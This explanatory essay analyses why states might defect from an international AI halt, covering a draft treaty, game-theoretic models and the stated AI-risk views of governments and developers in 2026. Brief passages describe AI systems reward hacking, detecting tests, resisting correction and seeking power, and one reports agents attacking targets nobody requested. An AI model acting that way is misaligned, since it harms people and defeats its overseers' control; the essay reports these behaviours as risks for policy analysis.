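# Differing national views of AI risk as a cause of defection from an AI halt

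## What is an AI halt, and what would count as defecting from it?

An AI halt is an agreement among states to stop developing artificial intelligence beyond a set level until they can do so safely. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, though researchers and campaigners have drafted several. If states did conclude one, it could fail for the same reasons arms agreements usually do, because a member wants the weapon or suspects that its rival is building it. It could also fail because members disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A government that thinks the danger is remote, or that its engineers have already dealt with it, has little reason to keep making the sacrifices a halt requires.

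The danger comes mainly from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why alignment is hard. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Rewards also act only on behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers cannot infer a system's goal from its behaviour. Leading systems can also now frequently tell when someone is testing them. Many researchers expect a misaligned superintelligence to resist correction and take things humans need, even if it is not hostile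 to anyone, because power, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal.

Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to lead to an extremely bad outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

Those who want a halt argue that even a 10% chance of permanent loss is far too high. They also argue that no country can usefully halt alone. By one 2025 estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States.

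### A draft agreement

That estimate comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed proposal so far. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation long concerned with AI risk, published it in November 2025. It is written as a treaty, article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto.

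The central rule limits the computation used to train an AI model, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Members would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller ones would need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

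To enforce this, members would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, they would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared, monitored facilities. The limit is 16 because an owner who stayed just under it could do modest training but could hardly do the banned kind. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

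Members would also prohibit some research, chiefly on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. This ban is the most intrusive part of the plan. The plan includes it because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, by about threefold each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take roughly 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> in five years, too few to trigger monitoring.

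Other drafts put the line elsewhere. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent proposals and found thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. (The thresholds do not all trigger the same duties, which accounts for some of it.)

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They expect the will to appear once leaders understand the risk, which in effect means once governments come to share their own view of it. The parties already take that view in the draft's preamble, where they declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. About half the surveyed researchers might hesitate to sign that statement.

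### Ways of defecting

Defection here means refusing to join a halt, leaving it, or breaking it openly or in secret.

A state can stay out of a halt by doing nothing, but leaving one is a legal act. Under the MIRI draft, a member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording familiar from arms control treaties. Because each state judges its own interests, a change of mind about the danger of AI could be enough. Before leaving, the state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face sanctions and, as a last resort, force from the coalition.

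A state that openly breaches a halt is betting that it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. MIRI describes this scenario in a follow-up post about countries outside the agreement. Inspections help little in this case, since they exist to expose hidden violations.

Secret breaches include undeclared data centres, falsified reports and research moved to a country outside the agreement. Large projects would be hard to hide because of the chips and electricity they need, but Scher and colleagues concede that other states might miss small teams using ordinary computers to work on alternatives to today's methods.

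Some conduct falls between compliance and defection. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would need consensus on the Executive Council, so either founding member could block an inspection of itself without breaking any rule. The draft also restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Whether research would do so is a matter of judgement, so a government that thinks a line of work is harmless may sincerely permit what its partners regard as a breach.

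### Three motives

We can learn little about why states defect from a list of the acts that count as defection. One state may leave a halt because it wants the wealth and military power that would come from building superintelligence first. Another may leave because it fears that other members are cheating and does not want to be the last one complying. A third may judge that the danger is small or has been solved.

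Belief-driven defection is defection that would not happen if the actor judged the danger as the other members do but kept its own ambitions and suspicions.

An example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows how the test works. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A government that cares above all about its own survival would therefore build. Suppose this happened under a halt. If the other members also put the chance of losing control at 10%, the United States would still build if it held their view, so the cause is fear of China. If they put it at 30%, the United States would hold back if it held their view, because losing control would be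 more likely than China building superintelligence. The defection is then belief-driven, although the United States reasons the same way in both cases.

Nobody can run this test on a real government. Governments have mixed motives, and one that wants the advantages of advanced AI has good reason to profess doubt about the danger, since doubt sounds better than ambition. What a government said and did before the halt, when it had no defection to excuse, is probably better evidence of what it believes than the reasons it gives for defecting.

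One government's doubt about the danger can also lead another to defect. MIRI warns that members who discover a forbidden project and are not certain they can stop it may abandon the agreement and join the race. Such a member may take the danger as seriously as anyone. Under the test, its defection comes from fear, but the forbidden project may have begun because another government did not believe in the danger.

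### What states can disagree about

Risk perception is an actor's estimate of how likely, how bad and how near a catastrophe is. States can differ on any one of these, and also on whether a fix exists, how much they could gain from advanced AI and what other states believe.

Probability gets the most attention, though some doubters give no number for it. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues read this as an argument for discounting the threat, and reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

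Governments may also disagree about how severe a catastrophe would be. A government that thinks of uncontrolled AI as a very large industrial accident, damaging but survivable, may accept odds of catastrophe that a government picturing extinction would not. The decision depends on how severe the catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe victory at 1 and let the harm from a catastrophe exceed it. An influential earlier model of AI races did not allow this.

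States can also disagree about timing, which is easier to overlook. Suppose states A and B both see a 20% chance that the first superintelligence ends in catastrophe, but A expects it in three years and B in twenty-five. A sees the halt as preventing an imminent risk. B expects to forgo two decades of medical progress, economic growth and military strength before the halt prevents anything, and it expects alignment research to have improved by then anyway. B might well sign later but wants out now, even though a poll about probability alone would show the two governments in complete agreement. Such a gap in forecasts is realistic. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, while many experts now expect human-level AI within a decade. Scher and colleagues would reply to B that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities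 will appear, and that chips will spread in the meantime. B may not accept the first point, which is itself a claim about timing.

States may also agree that misaligned superintelligence would be terrible but disagree about whether someone has solved the alignment problem. Rendall and colleagues note that even actors trying to behave responsibly are likely to differ over what is safe. They connect this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides for everyone because any of them can go ahead alone. A halt with many capable members could therefore fail if the most optimistic one judges that it is safe to proceed.

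The size of the prize depends on the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first to build superintelligence safely would be than the runner-up. Some analysts expect the winner to dominate the world, while others expect a lead that espionage would soon erase. A state that disagrees with its partners only about the size of this advantage shares their view of the danger, so if it defects, its motive is to win the prize.

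Finally, states have second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other actors believe. If a state wrongly thinks its rival isn't worried about AI risk, it will expect the rival to cheat and will prepare for that. The rival may then take these preparations as a sign that the state itself was never worried.

### The vocabulary of games

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of agreements enforced through AI chips, reduces a decision based on these judgements to one comparison: whether the added chance of winning the race outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. Both quantities are estimates, and the answer also depends on what the rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, assigns each player a payoff for every outcome, a number representing how good that player considers the outcome. An outcome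 is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

Two simple games dominate the debate about AI races. In each, two states choose whether to halt or to race. The table ranks the four outcomes for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other state's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome for state A | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
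|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B halts | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A halts, B races | 1 | 1 |
| Stable outcomes | Both race | Both halt, or both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred a joint halt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post, attributes this structure to the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will", which it disputes. In the trust game, or stag hunt, a state wants to halt if its rival halts and to race if its rival races. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety tests built on classic games, uses both games, treating capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

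Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it must be a trust game, in which the only reason to defect is the belief that someone else is defecting. They add that trust need not be complete. If we treat the table's rankings as actual payoffs, for example, halting beats racing when the rival is more than 50% likely to halt. If the value of a joint halt rises from 4 to 10, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

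This analysis depends on the payoffs each state perceives, so a government that fears catastrophe faces a trust game, while one that does not faces a prisoner's dilemma over the same technology. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on how harmful they think losing control would be, but they assume in their model that this harm is the same for both states and leave differing beliefs to future work. As a first step toward modelling those differences, suppose state A has the trust game payoffs in the table and state B has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. B races whatever A does, and if A understands this, it races too. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome, even though A would most prefer a joint halt.

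## How differently do governments and AI developers judge the danger?

Governments seldom quantify their fear of an AI catastrophe, so outsiders must infer it from speeches, social media posts, laws and official journals. In late 2026, none of the governments discussed below was calling for a halt. The heads of the leading American AI companies sounded more alarmed than the governments that would have to negotiate a halt.

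### The United States

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026) explains that he was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, who had asked for more government oversight. He said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

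In the same posts, Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and AP notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. The administration presumably banned it because it thinks some AI is dangerous, though its strained relationship with Anthropic may also have been a reason.

American policy in September relied on the companies' goodwill. On the 29th, their executives signed an accord at the White House. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The signatories called their commitment "morally binding". Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public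 authority the power to receive reports or punish breaches.

Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This makes official American statements easy to misread. When Trump promises that the United States will lead the world in super intelligence, he may mean ordinary chatbots as much as systems more capable than humans. A negotiated ban on "super intelligence" in the American sense would cover all AI.

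On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026), its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) adds that the group has 120 days to report on risks as well as opportunities, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

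Trump's tone then changed. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements need careful management but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The next day, after meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and gives little further detail.

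Trump may have changed his mind in the two months or so between his hoax remark and his statement on joint guardrails, but neither necessarily reflects his private view. He had a reason to play down the danger if he wanted American firms to race, and a reason to sound agreeable after meeting Xi. His view of the winner's advantage is clearer. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That belief would weigh against a halt even for a president who took the danger seriously.

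The president has called the danger a hoax, but other American politicians have passed or drafted laws to address it. California already requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including those in which they lose control of a system, and in June members of both parties in Congress drafted a bill with special rules for the most powerful models.

### China

Chinese officials talk readily about the risks of AI, but they tend to put risks other than human extinction first. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal risks, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, observes that the essay did not mention human extinction. Chen was most concerned about deepfakes and influence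 operations that could upset social stability, followed by cyber threats.

Beijing also rejected American calls to slow down. It dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and, as Thorbecke wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back. But Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same loss-of-control risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Their objection to an American proposal to slow down is therefore poor evidence that they think the danger is imaginary.

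Xi told his hosts in Washington on 24 September that both countries should ensure AI is "always under human control". That phrase fits almost any policy, since a government could use it whether it trusted its engineers to keep control or expected them to fail.

The clearest official warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan) (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraint. Qing Yuan also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations, and that this might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk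 in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. The author wants red lines and human control of AI, but also reasonable room for industry to experiment. The author proposes that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay attacks unilateral export controls and does not call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs adds that some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a shift in policy, and that some understand the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. It is significant that a Party author can now say in print that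 AI might end humanity, but the author doesn't indicate how likely that is.

The *Qiushi* essay also argues that states endorse the same broad principles but understand safety differently, and that this is one reason the principles so rarely become rules that all of them apply.

### Europe and the states behind the leaders

Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reports that Europe and China were both calling for guardrails after Trump's September posts. European Union law already places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because those models might pose "systemic risk". But *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by the British think tank Chatham House, is pessimistic about the prospects for international rules and says rapid progress might need a crisis. It describes an EU retreating from safety towards competitiveness. France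 and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for large general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to an AI Safety Institute, but a later government that had promised regulation concentrated on attracting American investment.

Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat to industry pressure, the wish for growth and fear of an American backlash. The EU could have retreated for any of these reasons without lowering its estimate of the danger. Weak rules, like strong words, are therefore an unreliable sign of how worried a government is.

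Other states with AI ambitions have begun to single out the most powerful systems. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), mentions a frontier risk framework in the United Arab Emirates, where the company G42 increases scrutiny as models reach set levels of ability. South Korean law identifies high-performance systems partly by training computation, with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a reference point, and a Chinese framework has a special tier near the same level. These thresholds for closer scrutiny are about a hundred times higher than the limit on training computation in MIRI's draft treaty.

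India and many poorer countries are mainly concerned with who will have access to frontier models and on what terms. Chatham House finds that anxiety about access has made middle powers less keen on strict rules. World Bank figures cited in *Qiushi* help to explain this anxiety, as they show that a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture capital investment in the industry. A government outside that group could accept the whole argument about misaligned superintelligence and still resist a halt, because it would expect the halt to preserve the gap.

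### Misuse and loss of control

Governments agree most about deliberate misuse. GCSP finds that four concerns recur across countries: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. Almost no government disputes the biological danger. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Loss of control is the most debated of the four concerns and the hardest to define, but it does appear in national threat assessments.

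The GCSP piece promotes a report arguing for a global compact on extreme AI risks, so its author has some reason to stress agreement. Chatham House takes nearly the opposite view, that countries are increasingly unable to agree on fundamental questions. It adds that international agreements cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk. Both could be right, since governments can agree on a list of dangers but disagree about how large each one is.

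A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a virus can have its country's models tested before release, closely guarded and supplied only to vetted customers. American policy already leans this way. In June Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme, focused on cybersecurity, in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. These measures don't require developers to stop building models. Such a government may want the strongest model for itself, to defend against attackers, unless it expects others to steal or copy whatever it makes.

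Keeping an AI system out of the wrong hands does not remove the danger that its owner will lose control of it. Fear of losing control is the main argument for a halt, and it is the fear governments share least. Governments could therefore cooperate extensively on misuse, with common tests and a US-China channel for discussing AI risks, without coming much closer to a halt.

### The developers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than any of these governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was speeding up the building of better AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of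 dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

Amodei proposed pacing AI development, which he wrote does not mean stopping training or technical progress. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access like that of employees. Anthropic promised to allow this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The steps need not come strictly in that order.

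Amodei also expects AI to be capable of curing most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his reckoning a long delay would lead to many preventable deaths. A person can fear a catastrophe and still oppose a halt to prevent those deaths. He added that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI, which could give some support to readers in Beijing who suspected a plan to hold China back.

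According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The signatories could all want those tools and still disagree about how soon anyone should use them.

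On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Amodei's second essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei now proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. People who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about how much of it ordinary competence would remove.

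Some of the companies' staff are more worried than their leaders. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over what he considered reckless risks, and one of the company's senior safety researchers estimated a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, according to ABC News. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Employees who talk to reporters may not be typical of their colleagues. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

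That 10% estimate and Trump's "hoax" are further apart than the two governments visibly were in late November, when both were talking about guardrails and neither was proposing to slow down. Divisions this large within one country make its official view less stable, because an election or an influential new presidential adviser could change that view even if the evidence stayed the same.

Many critics of pacing object to the people warning of the danger or to the remedy they propose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wants people to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Fudenberg and Koh cite other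 critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms.

Trump took the opposite view of who would profit, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly implemented. If he is right about the cost, the executives' request is good evidence that they believe their own warnings, since few people would ruin themselves over a hoax. The request is much weaker evidence if the critics are right that regulation would protect the leading firms.

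Evidence about Chinese developers is thinner. jacquesthibs has the impression that they increasingly expect AI to match humans but do not yet take seriously the idea of AI far beyond human ability. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the process Amodei wants to limit. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. Liu feared that a few firms would control the best AI, and he especially did not want Anthropic to be one of them, so an appeal from Anthropic to slow down together is unlikely to persuade him.

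### Surveys

Surveys provide numbers that official statements lack. The largest survey of experts is the one mentioned earlier, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, which had more than 2,700 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control the AI, although an outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. The averages were higher, about 16% and 19%, because some respondents gave very large numbers. Yet about two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

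Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, so their figures may be a poor guide to what researchers think at the end of 2026. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world.

Estimates of the danger also depend on the method and on which experts are asked. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. A government looking for scientific support could find a respectable source for either number.

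Polls of the public mostly measure milder concerns than fear of superintelligence. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Someone worried about losing a job or about faked videos would count as concerned, so the results are little evidence of how many people fear superintelligence. Pew also did not poll China. The results do not predict what governments will say, either. The American public was among the most worried in the survey, but a year later the US president was calling the worst fears about AI a hoax.

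## When does doubting the danger make it rational to break a halt?

Whether a government keeps or breaks a halt doesn't depend only on how dangerous it thinks AI is. It also depends on what the government hopes to win, how much racing would improve its chances and what it expects its rival to do. Roussel and colleagues combine these factors in a model simple enough to work through by hand. They wrote it to show that a halt can serve a state's self-interest, but it also shows how the state's interest in halting fades as its fear declines.

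### The choice between pausing and racing

In this model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each decides once whether to pause or race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, it wins safely. A pause therefore delays superintelligence but does not prevent it. The 15% is a judgement, between the 5% median for extinction mentioned earlier and the 31% from an older survey for bad and extremely bad outcomes combined.

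A safe win scores 1 and a catastrophe scores −*C*, where *C* is how bad the state considers a catastrophe. A safe loss scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If *W* is 1, a safe loss scores 0, so even a state with a *C* of 0.5 regards catastrophe as worse than total defeat.

A state's chance of winning also depends on the capability gap, Δ, which is the front-runner's lead, and on technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), which includes doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. The larger σ is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects the outcome. Racing gives a state a boost, *B*, equal to the risk it runs divided by σ. If the risk is 0.15 and σ is 0.2, *B* is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. If an equally capable rival pauses, that boost raises the state's chance of winning from 50% to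 68%.

The model yields two thresholds for *C*. Above the cooperation threshold, a state prefers to pause, provided its rival pauses. Above the unilateral threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Let *r* be the risk from racing and *L* the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. Then:

Cooperation threshold = (*W* / *r*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *L* − 1

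Unilateral threshold = ((1 − *r*) × *W* / *r*) × (*e*<sup>*B*</sup> − 1) × *L* − 1

For equally capable states, *L* is 0.5. If *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.2, the cooperation threshold is 0.76 and the unilateral threshold is 2.16.

Roussel and colleagues call the resulting situations "worlds". If both states have a *C* below 0.76, they are in the Preemption world and both race. If both are between 0.76 and 2.16, they are in the Trust world and play the trust game described earlier. If both are above 2.16, they are in the Safe Harmony world, and each pauses whatever the other does.

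In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose one state's lead gives it a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader's thresholds fall to −0.05 and 0.70, while the laggard's rise to 1.57 and 3.63, because the laggard has more to gain from extra speed. A shared *C* of 1.5 would sustain a pause between equals, but here the laggard breaks it. On this reasoning, a halt will hold only if the country that is behind, at present China, fears catastrophe more than the leader does.

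Confidence also encourages racing. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, a lone racer beats an equal rival 82% of the time, and the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible may therefore be a better partner in a halt than one that is sure it could build superintelligence.

### Two states that disagree

Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, so the results below are not their findings. They extend the model by giving each state its own *C*. The table shows how three states with different fears would value each outcome when their capabilities are equal, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.2.

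| Outcome for the state | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1.5 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Best policy | Race | Do as the rival does | Pause |

A mutual pause is worth 0.50 to every state because it gives each an even chance of a safe win. The state with a *C* of 0.5 does slightly better by racing alone, which is worth 0.53 to it. It wins 68% of the time, and each win is worth an average of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.775.

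Suppose this doubter has agreed to a halt with a state whose *C* is 1.5, and then races. Its partner would have kept a mutual pause, but must now choose between racing too, worth 0.20, and being left behind, worth 0.17, so it races. Only the doubter defects because of its beliefs about the danger. The doubter also loses, because it broke the halt to gain 0.03 and ends up in a mutual race that it values at 0.15 less than the halt.

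If the partner's *C* is 3, the partner pauses alone and loses the race 68% of the time. It accepts this because it still wins about a third of the time, which lowers the risk of catastrophe to about 10%, compared with 15% if both race. This is Subversion even though neither state is a laggard, because it results from a difference in belief instead of the earlier capability gap.

A state may also agree with its partners about how bad a catastrophe would be but think it less likely. If it puts the risk from racing at 3% instead of 15%, and the boost from racing stays at 0.75, its cooperation threshold rises to 7.8 and its unilateral threshold to 17.1. In the original formula the boost shrinks along with the risk, which would give thresholds of only 1.3 and 1.6. A fixed boost suits a disagreement about danger better, because a sceptic thinks that cutting the same corners saves the same time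 but does less harm.

With the boost fixed, a state will keep a mutual pause if the perceived risk multiplied by (1 + *C*) is at least 0.26. A state that thinks extinction 1.5 times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1.5) needs to see a risk of about 11%. Two well-advised governments could differ widely in the risk they see, as forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament show. A government that adopted the AI experts' median of 3% would stay in if it thought extinction about 8 times as bad as winning is good, while one that adopted the superforecasters' 0.38% would have to think it about 68 times as bad. Those forecasts were for any AI extinction by 2100, so they are only a rough guide to the risk from a race. Some governments might well think extinction that bad, so a low estimate of the odds does not by itself rule out a halt.

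The answer also depends on what a government expects the halt to lead to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that nobody builds superintelligence during a pause, and that a state that builds alone is sure to get it first. Keeping the halt is then rational only if the perceived risk multiplied by (1 + *C*) is at least 1. A 10% risk is enough if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. But the state with a *C* of 1.5 would now keep the halt only if it saw a risk of at least 40%. A government that expects the halt to end in a safe system that it might build itself will therefore stay in at a much lower perceived risk than one that expects the halt to last forever.

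### What each state thinks the other believes

A state between the two thresholds does best by matching its rival, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to race. With a *C* of 1.5, pausing gains it 0.076 if the rival also pauses and loses it 0.032 if the rival races. It should therefore leave the halt only if it puts the chance of the rival racing above about 70%. With a *C* of 1, the gain is only 0.025 and the loss is 0.056, which lowers the cutoff to about 30%. With a *C* of 2, the cutoff is about 94%.

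A halt can therefore break between states that agree about the danger, because of what each believes about the other's beliefs. Suppose both have a *C* of 1, and each thinks there is a 35% chance that the other is a sceptic who will race. Both race, although neither is a sceptic. A state with a *C* of 1.5 might keep to the halt despite much greater doubt about its partner. But if it knows that its partner has a *C* of 1 and that the partner suspects it of scepticism, it will expect the partner to race and will race first.

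Careless public statements can therefore endanger a halt. Trump may have meant his "hoax" post for voters at home and for the companies asking for regulation. But if it raised Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States would break a halt from 20% to 35%, that would be enough to make a Chinese government with a *C* of 1 leave the halt, whatever Trump privately thought.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result in *Racing to Ruin* for two firms, each unsure whether the other is the kind that never stops. The firms always race to disaster when trust is low, may race or stop when it is moderate, and very probably stop when it is high.

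### When one racer endangers everyone

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, makes a different assumption about who creates the danger. In its model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human cognition on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm. The choice has the same structure as deciding whether to keep to a halt, although the baseline pace is not itself a halt.

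A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first. Its gain from accelerating is that improvement multiplied by the difference between the first country's payoff and the second's. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared cost, and in a trust game if the cost is greater.

For example, suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and two countries have an even chance of being first if both keep to the baseline. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance to 70%, its expected gain is 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6. A country that puts the shared harm from accelerating at 2 will hold back if its rival does, while one that puts it at 1 will accelerate.

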